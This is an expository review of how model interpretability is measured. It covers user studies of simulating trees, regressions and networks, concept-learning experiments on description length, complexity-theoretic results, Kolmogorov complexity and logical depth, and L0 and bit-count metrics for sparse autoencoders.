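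Each participant worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, trained on artificial datasets with two, three or five input variables. Participants saw the tree as a diagram. For the other two models, they filled in a worksheet that led them through the multiplications and additions. A logistic regression worksheet contained one weighted sum, while the researchers' example of a network worksheet contained seven.

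Participants first worked out whether the model's answer was yes or no. They then saw the same input with one value changed and gave the new answer. For the second question, they could look at their earlier calculations, but the worksheet had no blanks for new ones. Slack and colleagues analysed the 930 people who passed a simple addition test and said they had really tried.

| Correct answers, out of 930 | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
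|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 717 (77%) | 592 (64%) | 556 (60%) |
| Changed input | 719 (77%) | 579 (62%) | 499 (54%) |
| Both | 594 (64%) | 425 (46%) | 337 (36%) |

Guessing would give about 50 percent on each question and 25 percent on both. People did significantly better with trees than with logistic regression or a network. They did not do significantly better with logistic regression than with a network on the original input, but they did on the changed input, where people with a network did no better than chance.

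These scores are low for tasks that come with full instructions. If everyone who couldn't work out the original answer guessed, about 54 percent of people correctly completed the tree, 27 percent the logistic regression and 20 percent the network. The real figures may differ, since someone who makes an arithmetic mistake isn't guessing, but many participants clearly couldn't run even the models that researchers usually call interpretable.

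People took longer as the number of operations increased across all the models, most clearly on the original input. Some spent more than half an hour on a single network. Accuracy fell clearly as operations increased within trees, but showed no clear trend for logistic regressions or networks. Slack and colleagues point out that the counts for these two models covered a narrower range, and that some participants may not have understood the worksheets at all.

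The differences between models are also hard to attribute to the number of steps. The operation counts for logistic regressions and networks didn't overlap, so a larger count always came with a different kind of model. Trees differed from both in layout. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle beyond about 100 operations, but only the largest networks needed that many, and the researchers acknowledge that the difficulty could come from the networks rather than the count.

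People answered the second question much faster than the first. The researchers infer that participants reasoned about the change without running the whole model again. Some may have just repeated their first answer, which would have been right half the time. But people scored high on trees, so at least for trees, many must have done more than repeat their first answer.

An operation count describes one procedure for getting the answer, but a reader may also know a shortcut. On the last line of the logistic regression worksheet, participants had to calculate 1/(1 + 2.7^(−total)) and answer yes if the result was above 0.5. The result is above 0.5 exactly when the total is positive, so anyone who noticed this could skip the most awkward calculation.

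### A formula that scores other formulas

An operation count also gives an addition the same weight as a cosine. In *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues tried to learn better weights from people. They generated 1,000 random mathematical expressions and wrote multiple-choice questions about them. Some questions asked for an expression's output or graph. Others asked how the expression behaved as one variable changed, such as whether it was ever negative. They recruited 334 people through university mailing lists, Reddit and Twitter. Each person answered eight questions and rated their confidence in every answer.

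The researchers grouped expressions that had the same four counts and multiplied the share of correct answers in each group by the average confidence. They then fitted a linear model to the results, on a scale of roughly 0 to 100:

score = 79.1 − 0.2s − 0.5n − 3.4f − 4.5c

Here s is the number of symbols (variables, constants and operations), and n is the number of operations. f is the number of operations beyond ordinary arithmetic, such as sines and square roots, and c is the number of times one of these non-arithmetic operations applies directly to the result of another. A higher score means people should find the expression easier.

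| Expression | s | n | f | c | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x + 2y + 5z − 4 | 13 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 73.5 |
| sin(cos(x)) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 66.2 |

The second expression is far simpler by length or by number of operations, but it ranks as harder under the learned formula. Adding another weighted variable to the first expression would lower its score by 1.8 points. Putting the second inside another sine would lower its score by 8.6, almost as much as adding five weighted variables. This seems plausible for someone working without a calculator, who can add up a few small products but has no easy way to estimate the sine of a cosine.

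The weights are only rough, however. The formula explains about half of the variation in the survey scores, and its average error is 26 percent, so a gap of seven points is too small to rank two expressions confidently. The researchers had only 73 data points. They also couldn't cleanly separate the effects of symbols and operations, because in an expression that uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, the number of symbols is always one more than twice the number of operations. The weight of 0.2 therefore doesn't show that length hardly matters.

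The score mixes two kinds of question with people's confidence, so it doesn't measure simulatability alone. Many respondents came from research groups and were probably more comfortable with mathematics than most people who might use a model.

Virgolin and colleagues then used the formula to train models by genetic programming, a method that breeds candidate expressions and keeps the most promising. One version favoured expressions that fitted the data well and scored high on the formula, while the other favoured a good fit and few symbols. On most of the datasets, the first version found expressions that fitted better at a comparable point in the trade-off between fit and simplicity, although its advantage was less consistent on new data. These expressions were often longer but usually contained fewer functions and less nesting.

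The researchers considered the new expressions arguably easier to interpret, but they judged this from examples and didn't show the expressions to survey participants. The experiment is good evidence that a training method can optimise the learned score without losing accuracy. It is still unclear whether people would understand the resulting models better, particularly since an optimiser may find expressions that score well for reasons the survey never covered.

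One set of weights may not suit every reader. A follow-up, *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)* (2021), replaces the fixed formula with an estimate of interpretability for each user. During training, the user judges the models for which the estimate is most uncertain, and the system updates the estimate from those judgments.

### Choosing a tree by how fast people use it

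Researchers can measure people directly instead of using a formula. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) sought to minimise the average time people need to simulate a model. Every measurement requires a user study, so they needed a way to find a good model after testing only a few.

They started by training 500 decision trees to recognise edible mushrooms and 500 to predict incomes from US census data, and kept the search to trees that were accurate enough. Participants answered eight questions about one tree. From their response times, a statistical model estimated how long people would take with the untested trees, on the assumption that trees relying on similar variables take similar amounts of time. The procedure then chose the next tree by the rule

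estimated time − uncertainty of the estimate,

where the lowest value wins. It therefore favoured trees that were probably quick to use, but also tried trees about which it knew little. The researchers ran this for ten rounds on each dataset, and response times fell in both.

For every tree, they also recorded four counts that the procedure did not use: the number of boxes in the diagram, the average path length, the number of input variables, and the average number of different variables on a path. The procedure selected a tree with the fewest boxes and the shortest paths for the mushroom data, and one with the fewest variables for the census data. Path length is close to Slack and colleagues' operation count for trees, so the count that best explains response times in one dataset may be the wrong one to minimise in another.

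The evidence for this is thin. The mushroom experiment had only nine participants and the census experiment seven, all machine-learning researchers, and the differences in response time were not statistically significant. Each experiment was also a single run from one starting point. A pilot on Mechanical Turk compared a tree with medium-length paths and a tree with long ones. People averaged 31.6 seconds per question with the first and 30.9 with the second, but individuals varied so much that the comparison was not very informative.

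A test without people gave clearer results. The best tree by one count sometimes ranked far down the list by another, so a developer who minimises the wrong count can end up with a model that does badly on the right one. The researchers also found that measuring the right quantity on a small sample of cases was often better than measuring the wrong one exactly. This supports using small user studies over precise counts, as long as the study isn't too noisy and the developer cares about response time.

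### Readers who don't follow the procedure

The counts so far are based on the assumption that readers carry out the steps on the page. To find out what people do, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, asked 24 students to think aloud as they predicted how a neural network would classify wines or mushrooms. The students had help from two simpler models that approximated the network, a small decision tree and a linear model shown as a table of weights.

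With the tree, students followed the branches from the top. With the weights, some multiplied and added, but they rounded the numbers and ignored variables that contributed little. Others did no arithmetic and instead looked at bars showing whether each value was high or low, remembered which way each variable pushed the answer, and formed an overall impression. One person could therefore do six multiplications with the same six weights for which another did none.

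The students used four further strategies when they had to change one value so that the model would give the opposite answer. Some calculated the required change from the weights, while others estimated it by eye. With a tree, they moved a value across one of the cut-offs on the path. A few repeated a change from an earlier case, which took little effort but often didn't work.

In the main study, 340 people recruited online made 40 predictions and 40 such changes. They could see the explanation in half the cases and had to rely on memory in the other half. Some had the tree, some the weights, and some a mixture. The explanations agreed with the network in 90 percent of cases, so following them perfectly would not have given a perfect score.

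Each format was better in some conditions. For mushrooms, people who could see the tree predicted the network's output correctly 78.7 percent of the time, compared with 65.6 percent for people who could see the weights. For wine, once the explanation was hidden, people who had learned the weights were correct 72.3 percent of the time, compared with 63.9 percent for people who had learned the tree. Hiding the tree lowered accuracy by 11 to 15 percentage points, but hiding the weights made no significant difference. People who already relied on a general impression of the weights had little reason to look at them again.

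The changes were much harder. For wine, people succeeded in 43.6 percent of cases with the weights and 26.8 percent with the tree. For mushrooms, the formats did not differ significantly.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues also varied the size of each explanation. The trees were two or three questions deep, and the linear models had three or six nonzero weights. Size had no significant effect on accuracy, even though six weights require twice as many multiplications as three. But in the apartment-price experiments, people made much larger errors with eight visible variables than with two. The difference may come from the task, because a price depends on every term, while a yes-or-no answer depends only on whether the total is above or below zero, so a reader can often ignore the small terms and still be right. Bin Rawshan and colleagues also tested a narrow range of sizes, and their study could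 easily have missed a modest effect.

The researchers built a computer model of their participants called CoXAM. It has a memory in which items fade unless the simulated user keeps using them, and it chooses among the observed strategies by their value:

value = probability of success − cost of time × time taken.

In this model, reading a number takes one second and a mental calculation takes two. A reader who values time highly will therefore consider fewer variables or avoid arithmetic. The number of steps affects both which strategy a reader picks and how long it takes.

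To compare CoXAM with people, the researchers averaged accuracy for each of twelve combinations of dataset, format and whether the explanation was visible. For predictions, the simulated and real averages had a correlation of 0.91 and typically differed by 1.8 percentage points. For changes, the correlation was about 0.72 and the typical difference was 5.5 points. These are close matches, but the researchers had adjusted three settings to fit each participant's answers. The results therefore show that CoXAM can reproduce the behaviour of people it has data on, but not how well it would predict new people using a new explanation, which is what a developer would want.

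CoXAM's simulated users also did badly when they calculated with the wine data, getting 48.1 percent right, compared with 73.3 percent when they estimated by eye. With the mushroom data, calculation did better, at 62.7 percent against 52.8 percent. Bin Rawshan and colleagues attribute this to the larger numbers in the wine data, which were harder to multiply in one's head. An operation count would not reflect the size of the numbers. These figures come from simulated users, though, so they depend on the researchers' assumptions about how each strategy works.

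Bin Rawshan and colleagues recommend using CoXAM to form hypotheses and find likely problems before a user study, not to replace the study. Other researchers use language models as stand-ins for readers, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the models can bypass the explanation, in which case a correct prediction is no evidence that the explanation was useful.

### Questions that are hard even for a computer

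A computer can quickly work out a single output from a tree, a weighted sum or a neural network. People may have other questions about a decision, and some of these take much more computation to answer. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares kinds of model by how hard it is to answer such questions. Computational complexity is the study of how quickly the necessary work grows as a problem gets larger. The paper defines one kind of model as more interpretable than another for a given question if the question belongs to an easier complexity class for the first kind.

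The bank's loan policy illustrates their three main questions. An applicant has a steady income and a clean record but no guarantor, and the bank approves her.

1. What is the smallest number of facts that would have to change to reverse the decision? The answer is one, because she would be refused if she lost her income.
2. What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees the decision, whatever the others are? It has two members, her income and her record.
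3. If the bank knows only that she has a steady income, how many of the four combinations of the other facts lead to approval? Three do.

The table shows how hard each question is to answer for a model of any size. "Fast" means that some method can answer the question with work that grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. The other labels are complexity classes with no known fast method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

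| Question | Decision trees | Weighted sums | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Smallest guarantee | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete (harder still) |
| Number of approvals | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The order of difficulty for trees and weighted sums reverses between the second and third questions. To find the smallest guarantee in a weighted sum, a computer can rank the facts by how strongly they support the decision and add them up, starting with the strongest. In the loan example, the clean record contributes 0.41 points, which is below the cut-off of 0.70. Income brings the total to 0.78, and nothing about the guarantor can lower it, so these two facts guarantee approval. A tree has no such ranking. The path to an endpoint always gives one set of facts that guarantees the answer, but a smaller set may lead to the same answer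 through several branches, and finding it can require searching a huge number of combinations.

A computer can easily count approvals in a tree by starting at the endpoints and adding up the numbers on the way to the top. In a weighted sum, it has to count the combinations of weights that reach the cut-off. With 30 unknown facts, there are over a billion combinations, and no known shortcut gives the exact number for every set of weights. The disadvantage is smaller than it looks in the table, though. Barceló and colleagues show that exact counting is fast if the weights are small whole numbers, as in the version of the loan policy that gives one point per fact. A computer can also approximate the count quickly for any weights.

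All three questions are harder to answer for neural networks than for trees, and the first two are also harder for neural networks than for weighted sums. This matches the common view of which models are interpretable. To compare shallow networks with deep ones, Barceló and colleagues had to use a finer scale of difficulty. They proved, for example, that finding the smallest change is harder in networks with 36 layers than in networks with 6. The proof applies to networks whose weights have limited precision, and it relies on an unproved assumption that most researchers in the field accept.

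The ranking can change again if the question is about the whole model instead of one decision. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024), Bassan, Amir and Katz studied how hard it is to choose a set of input variables that is enough to determine the output. They proved that for weighted sums, this is harder when the set must work for every input than when it must work for only one. For trees and neural networks, the reverse is true.

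All these results concern how the work grows in the worst case, and Barceló and colleagues did no experiments with people. A loan officer could answer every question about the loan policy, including those that are NP-complete in general, by listing the eight kinds of applicant. A question that a computer answers quickly can be far too much work for a person if the tree has a million boxes. In the theory, finding the smallest change is equally easy for trees and weighted sums, but Bin Rawshan and colleagues' participants were much better at changing a wine's classification when they had weights. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their definition of interpretability is the right one, and they acknowledge that it depends on which questions one chooses.

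Size also matters in this theory, because a hard question may become manageable when the model is small. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) examines which limits have this effect, such as a cap on the number of rules or on the length of the explanation. A low rule count can make some questions easier to answer, but how much it helps depends on the question and the kind of model.

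## Description length and how people learn concepts

An operation count measures the work of applying a rule. Psychologists have more often studied how people learn a rule from examples. Their experiments provide the best psychological evidence for description length, because people tend to have more trouble learning concepts that take more symbols to write in logic. But the length depends on which logical symbols the researcher allows, and the experiments don't test how well people understand a rule they are given.

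### Six ways to sort eight objects

In 1961, Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins had people learn to sort eight objects into two groups of four. The objects differed in shape (square or triangle), colour (black or white) and size (large or small). There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight objects, but they fall into only six types because many have the same structure. For example, "the squares" and "the black objects" are the same type because each depends on a single property.

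In the formulas below, S means square, S′ means not square, B means black and L means large. Letters side by side mean "and", and a plus sign means "or". Each appearance of a letter counts as one literal.

| Type | One of the two groups | Formula | Literals |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | The squares | S | 1 |
| II | Black squares and white triangles | SB + S′B′ | 4 |
| III | All squares except the small white one, plus the small black triangle | S(B + L) + S′BL′ | 6 |
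| IV | All squares except the small white one, plus the large black triangle | S(B + L) + S′BL | 6 |
| V | All squares except the small white one, plus the small white triangle | S(B + L) + S′B′L′ | 6 |
| VI | Objects with an odd number of the properties square, black and large | S(BL + B′L′) + S′(BL′ + B′L) | 10 |

People learned Type I most easily, followed by Type II. Types III, IV and V were about equally hard, and Type VI was the hardest. Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, pointed out that Boolean complexity predicts this order exactly. Boolean complexity is the number of literals in the shortest formula that picks out the right objects. Listing the four members takes 12 literals for every type, so the measure shows how far a learner could compress the list.

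### Feldman's amoebas

Six types are too few to test a general law, so Feldman ran experiments with 41. These covered every kind of concept with three or four yes-or-no properties in which the smaller group has two, three or four members. The 215 participants saw drawings of amoebas that differed in the shape, size, shading and number of their nuclei. A screen showed all the possible amoebas, with the members of an invented species at the top and the rest at the bottom. This display lasted five seconds for each member of the smaller group. Participants then saw the amoebas one at a time and said whether each belonged to the species.

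Accuracy fell as formulas got longer. People also did better when the species was the smaller of the two groups. Together, these factors explained about half of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.50).

Feldman describes difficulty as "directly proportional" to Boolean complexity, which is too strong for a result that leaves half of the variation unexplained. Some of the explained half comes from the labelling of the groups, not from length. But the study times may have hidden part of the effect of length, because Feldman gave people more time to study larger groups, so that the sets of concepts would be about equally hard. When Feldman analysed the six sets separately, R² ranged from 0.37 to 0.98, but two of the sets contained only three types each, and a straight line can easily fit three points.

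Psychologists had known for decades that people learn "black and square" more easily than "black or square", although both formulas have two literals. The effect of labelling may explain the difference. "Black and square" describes one of the four combinations of colour and shape, and "black or square" describes three. Feldman argues that they are the same kind of concept with the labels swapped, and that people prefer the name to go to the smaller group. Formula length can't explain this preference, since a concept and its opposite always have the same length.

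In *The logic of human learning*, a commentary on the study, Chater (2000) called the result important but asked how far it would generalise beyond such concepts. In *Categorization Under Complexity*, Fass and Feldman (2002) tested a wide range of two-dimensional concepts, some highly irregular, and found that description length gave a good account of how well people learned them.

### Shorter formulas and less convenient objects

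Some of Feldman's formulas were not the shortest possible. Finding the shortest formula can take an impractical amount of computation, so Feldman used approximate methods such as factoring. Vigo (2006), in *A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, reported that simpler formulas change some of the complexity values considerably, and that the new values fail to predict the order of the six types.

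The Type III group consists of the small black objects and the large squares, so BL′ + SL describes it with four literals instead of six. Type IV needs only five, as S(B + L) + BL. Type V needs at least six, because each of its three properties sometimes counts in favour of membership and sometimes against it, so each letter must appear both with and without a prime. The shortest formulas for the six types therefore have 1, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 10 literals.

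Type I still has the shortest description and Type VI the longest. But Type III's is now as long as that of Type II, which people found easier, and Types III, IV and V have different lengths although people found them about equally hard. This removes the exact match that made the original result striking. It doesn't refute the broader trend across 41 types, but Feldman's figure of one half depends on approximate lengths.

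The order of difficulty of the six types also depends on the objects. Shape, colour and size are easy to see and name separately. Nosofsky and Palmeri (1996), in *Learning to classify integral-dimension stimuli*, gave 288 people objects whose properties are hard to separate, such as the brightness and saturation of a colour. With these objects, Type II became harder to learn than Types III, IV and V.

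Less extreme changes can also remove the advantage of Type II. *Abstraction versus Selective Attention in Classification Learning* (Kurtz, 2005) used patterned squares with fairly subtle differences. Students learning Type II gave the right answer 71 percent of the time during training, compared with 72 percent for Type IV. More of the Type II learners got a whole block of trials right (44 percent against 26 percent), but the difference was not statistically significant. In Type IV, every member has at least two of three typical properties, so someone who judges by overall resemblance will often be right without knowing a rule. Resemblance is much less useful in Type II, because a black square and a white triangle belong together.

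Instructions may matter for the same reason. According to *Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research*, Kurtz and colleagues argued in 2013 that the advantage of Type II depends on how strongly the instructions emphasise verbal rules. The Mechanical Turk study found that people learned Types II and IV at similar rates, even after it added a quiz to make sure they understood the task. But by the end, 73 percent had mastered Type II and 56 percent Type IV, so there was still some sign of the classic order.

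Moreton and Pertsova, in *Pastry phonotactics*, found that Type II was harder to learn than Types III and IV, both for patterns of speech sounds and for visual patterns with a matching structure. They suggest that people learned these patterns from cues instead of looking for a rule. Formula length seems to predict difficulty reasonably well when people can name the properties and are trying to find a rule, but poorly when they rely on resemblance.

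### Which logical operations people seem to use

Feldman's formulas use only "and", "or" and "not". If they could also use exclusive-or, which means one or the other but not both, Type II would need two literals ("square or white, but not both") and Type VI would need three. Type III would still need four, so its formula would be longer than the one for Type VI, the hardest type for people.

Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016), in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, used this dependence to infer from people's answers which logical language best explains them. They had 1,596 people on Mechanical Turk learn the meaning of an alien word, "wudsy". Each person saw 25 sets of one to five coloured shapes. For each set, they said which shapes were wudsy and then learned the right answers, with a five-second wait if they had made a mistake. Earlier sets stayed on the screen, so people had less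 to remember than Feldman's participants did. The study used 108 concepts, including some that depend on the other objects in the set, such as "the unique largest".

The researchers then simulated a learner that compares many possible formulas by the rule

P(formula | examples) ∝ P(formula) × P(examples | formula).

The first factor on the right is the formula's probability before the learner sees any examples. It is the product of the probabilities of the choices needed to build the formula, so longer formulas usually start with a lower probability. The second factor is higher for formulas that fit the examples. The researchers fitted the learner's settings to people's answers for one sequence of examples, then tested its predictions on a second sequence. The table shows how much of the variation (R²) the learner explained for concepts that ordinary logic can express.

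| What the simulated learner used | Individual answers | Average difficulty of concepts |
|---|---|---|
| And, or, not, implies, if and only if | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| And, or, not | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Only "not both" | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| The first language, with no preference for short formulas | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| Similarity to earlier examples, with no formulas | 0.55 | 0.15 |

The strongest evidence for description length comes from removing the learner's preference for short formulas. The learner could still predict many individual answers, but its score for predicting which concepts people would find difficult fell from 0.60 to 0.06.

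The evidence about particular operations is weaker. "Not both" can express every concept that "and", "or" and "not" can, but it takes four literals to express "circle or blue". The language with five operations predicted people's answers significantly better than the language with only "not both", but not significantly better than the language with "and", "or" and "not". That three-operation language predicted average difficulty better than the five-operation one. Piantadosi and colleagues think people probably have more than those three operations, mainly because adding "if and only if" improved predictions for concepts that involve exclusive-or.

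People can have such an operation and still find Type VI hard, because some operations can take more bits to describe than others. In coding theory, a choice with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. If "and" had a probability of 1/4 and exclusive-or had a probability of 1/64, "and" would take two bits and exclusive-or six. In the fitted learner, "if and only if" and "implies" did have low probabilities. A count that weights every symbol equally would not reflect these differences.

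The choice of input variables also matters. "Large or medium" was in the easiest third of the 108 concepts, while "large or small" was in the middle third. The two formulas have the same length if the three sizes are separate labels, but people can see that large and medium are next to each other in size. Part of the difference may come from the examples each group happened to see.

High accuracy didn't always mean that people had found the right concept. Someone who thinks "wudsy" means "one of the largest" when it means "the unique largest" will usually be right, and will be wrong only when objects tie for largest. Participants' descriptions didn't show which meaning they had learned, because people in both groups wrote "tallest".

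### Kolmogorov complexity and its constant

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. It is an attempt to measure description length without choosing a special language for each problem. Galbrun (2022), in *The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining*, illustrates it with a text that repeats the word "baobab" a thousand times. A one-line program can print this text, but if the same letters were in random order, the program would have to contain the text itself.

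The length still depends on the programming language, but only up to a point. Suppose U and V are two general-purpose languages. Anyone can turn a V program into a U program by putting an interpreter in front of it, which is a U program that runs V programs. The interpreter has the same length whatever the program does. The same trick works in the other direction, so

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c,

where K_U(x) is the complexity of object x in language U, and c depends on the two languages but not on x. This is the invariance theorem, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed in the 1960s.

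If c is 1,000 bits, the choice of language can change the complexity of a ten-million-bit file by at most 0.01%. But the three versions of the loan policy took 16, 27 and 128 bits, so a difference of up to 1,000 bits could put them in any order. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer one ranking of such small models to another. Even 1,000 bits would be very short for an interpreter, since it is only 125 characters of ordinary text.

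Changing the language can even make any chosen model the simplest. One way is to put a 1 in front of every program in an ordinary language and let a single 0 stand for the chosen model. That model is then one bit long, and everything else is one bit longer than before. The new language still satisfies the theorem, but nobody would understand the model any better.

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every object, so researchers who use the minimum description length principle choose a more restricted description language. They add the bits needed to describe a model to the bits needed to describe the data with the model's help, and pick the model with the lowest total. Galbrun notes that researchers can choose an encoding that penalises patterns they consider less useful, which can lead to accusations of biasing the result. Researchers have the same freedom when they score sparse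 autoencoders in bits.

### Four-bit parity

The invariance theorem does not apply to restricted languages such as logical formulas, where the difference between description lengths in two languages can grow without limit. Suppose four switches control a light that is on when an odd number of them are on. This function is called four-bit parity.

The switches have 16 settings, and the light is on in eight of them: four with one switch on and four with three. An or-of-ands formula joins several "and" conditions with "or". If one of these conditions left out a switch, it would cover two settings that differ only in that switch, and the light would be off in one of them. Each condition therefore has to mention all four switches and can cover only one setting, so the formula needs 8 × 4 = 32 literals. With exclusive-or, the formula is

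a ⊕ b ⊕ c ⊕ d,

which has four. Formulas that can nest "and" and "or" freely need 16. For n switches, the or-of-ands takes n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ literals and the exclusive-or takes n, so with ten switches the lengths are 5,120 and 10.

Most people would probably find this model easy to use if someone told them to count the switches that are on and check whether the number is odd. They could also quickly answer a simple counterfactual question, because flipping any one switch changes the light. Learning the model from examples would probably be harder, since people found Type VI, which is parity with three properties, the hardest of the six types to learn.

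Feldman's results don't carry over directly to models that people can read, because his participants had to find a pattern and remember it. In Lage and colleagues' experiments, the rules stayed on the screen, and an extra line added only about a second. Feldman's task is closer to that of someone who sees a model's predictions but not its workings, such as the participants in the apartment-price experiments who had to guess what a hidden model would predict. Description length has decent support in that situation. When the model is visible, a formula with fewer literals may be quicker to use, but only if the reader already knows the operations that make it short.

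### Rule 110 and logical depth

Even a reader who understands every symbol of a short rule may not be able to predict what it does. Rule 110 is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are on or off and all change together according to a fixed rule. A cell's next state depends on itself and its two neighbours, which can be in eight combinations, so eight bits are enough to specify the rule:

| Left, cell, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
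|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state of the cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row is the number 110 in binary. A cell will be on if it or its right-hand neighbour is on now, unless the cell and both its neighbours are all on. This rule takes five literals, half as many as Type VI. Starting from a single cell that is on, the pattern grows to the left: 1, 11, 111, 1101, 11111, 110001.

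Anyone can work out the next row of Rule 110, or say how it would change if one cell were different. Predicting rows far in the future is much harder. Matthew Cook proved in a 2004 paper that Rule 110 is computationally universal, so with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation a computer can. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. No procedure can therefore answer every question about Rule 110's long-run behaviour, such as whether a certain pattern will ever appear.

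Some starting rows are easy. If every cell is off, every cell stays off. A person can also find the result after any fixed number of steps by running the rule, but a thousand steps from a single cell take about half a million look-ups. An operation count would measure this work, which the eight-bit description length doesn't reflect.

Charles Bennett introduced a measure of this hidden work, called logical depth, in the 1980s. It is roughly the time that a nearly shortest program needs to produce an object. More exactly, if T(p) is the running time of program p, |p| its length and K(p) its Kolmogorov complexity, the depth of x is

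D_s(x) = the smallest T(p) among programs p that produce x and have |p| − K(p) < s.

The condition excludes any program that can be shortened by s bits or more. Without it, every object would have a fast qualifying program that contains the object and prints it. The allowance of s bits is there because a program slightly longer than the shortest one may be much faster.

A thousand repetitions of "baobab" are shallow because the short program that prints them is also fast. A random text is shallow too, since its shortest program just prints a stored copy of it. A late row of Rule 110 can be deep if the only short program that produces it has to run the rule for a long time. Kolmogorov complexity is high for the random text and low for the other two, so it can't distinguish the repeated word from the late row.

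A neural network can have a short description for the same reason. Suppose a researcher trains one to add numbers, using examples that a program generates. The training program and its random seed determine every weight. They might be only a few hundred lines long even if the network has ten million weights, so the network's Kolmogorov complexity is low. But someone who read those lines would learn how the researcher made the network and almost nothing about how it adds.

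Logical depth better describes what makes such cases difficult, but it isn't a practical score for models because no program can compute it in general. There also seem to be no experiments on whether it predicts how well people understand a model. And it concerns exact outputs, while people often need only less precise predictions. For example, a chess player can be fairly sure that a strong program will beat her without being able to predict its next move.

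## Active features in sparse autoencoders

Reading the program that trained a network reveals little about how the network works, so researchers also look inside it for parts that people can understand one at a time, often using sparse autoencoders. They usually try to keep L0 low, where L0 is the number of learned features active on one input, such as a token. A low L0 gives a reader fewer features to look at, but it doesn't necessarily mean she can understand them. Most of the evidence on whether people can understand the features comes from language models acting as judges.

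### How researchers train an SAE

An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes the activations of one layer, a list of numbers x, and gives each feature in the dictionary a strength, which is zero for most of them. The decoder tries to rebuild x by multiplying each feature's direction by its strength and adding up the results:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_D d_D + b

Here z is a feature's strength, d is its direction, D is the number of features in the dictionary and b is a constant. In the standard version, training adjusts both parts to minimise

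loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_D|).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes weak ones to zero, and λ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up for sparsity. Training doesn't penalise L0 directly because L0 changes only in whole steps, so a tiny adjustment to the weights usually leaves it unchanged and doesn't show how to lower it. Newer designs control L0 in other ways. TopK keeps the k strongest features and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more features than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature.

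L0 became the stand-in for interpretability partly because training can't directly optimise people's ratings. Superposition also provides a theoretical reason. If a network stores many concepts as overlapping directions but uses only a few at a time, a dictionary that can rebuild each of its activations from a few directions should contain those concepts.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this reasoning on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active at a time on average, and gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and a target L0 of 20. When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs accounted for about 67 percent of the variation in the activations but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, found 3 of the 3,200. The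 fourth, TopK, found 99.9 percent, so the task was possible.

Real features differ greatly in how often they occur. When Korznikov and colleagues simulated this, all four SAE designs explained 71 percent of the variation, but TopK found only 43 percent of the features and the others found 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them the most common ones. An SAE can therefore have the right L0, the right dictionary size and a fairly accurate reconstruction, and still consist mostly of the wrong features. Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so it is unclear how often this happens in practice.

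### Counting bits instead of features

L0 also has an obvious loophole, which is that a large enough dictionary can contain a separate entry for every input. L0 is then 1, the lowest possible value, but the SAE is only a look-up table. To close the loophole, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, score SAEs by description length. They imagine sending a network's activations to a friend in two parts: the features active on each token, and the decoder that turns them back into activations. The sender needs to send the decoder only once, so with enough tokens the features make up nearly all of the cost. For each active feature, the sender has to specify which of the D features it is, which takes log₂ D bits, and how strong it is, which takes B bits. The total for one token is at most

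L0 × (B + log₂ D).

A larger dictionary usually allows fewer active features (a lower L0) at the same accuracy, but each active feature then takes more bits to identify. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call simplicity measured in entities parsimony and simplicity measured in bits conciseness. They note that counting entities treats a very complicated entity and a very simple one as equal.

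The table applies the formula to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, with 7 bits per value.

| How to send one token's activations | L0 | Dictionary size | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| The raw activations | 768 | none | 5,376 |
| One entry for every possible text | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 2,006 |

The last row assumes texts of 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257. Naming one entry takes 128 × log₂ 50,257, or about 1,999 bits, and its strength takes another 7. Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993 bits for this case, which is 1,999 multiplied by 7 instead of 1,999 plus 7. Their conclusion that the typical SAE gives the shortest description still holds after the correction. But the SAE's advantage over the look-up table falls from a factor of 10 to 1.4, and the look-up table now gives a shorter description than the raw activations.

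Even the corrected comparison is rough. It favours the SAE, which captures only 93 percent of the variation, while the other two methods are exact. But the formula also leaves out the decoder, which contains the dictionary and would need to be counted only once. Leaving it out is reasonable for a dictionary of 25,000 entries, but the look-up table would have about 10⁶⁰² entries, and counting them would rule it out.

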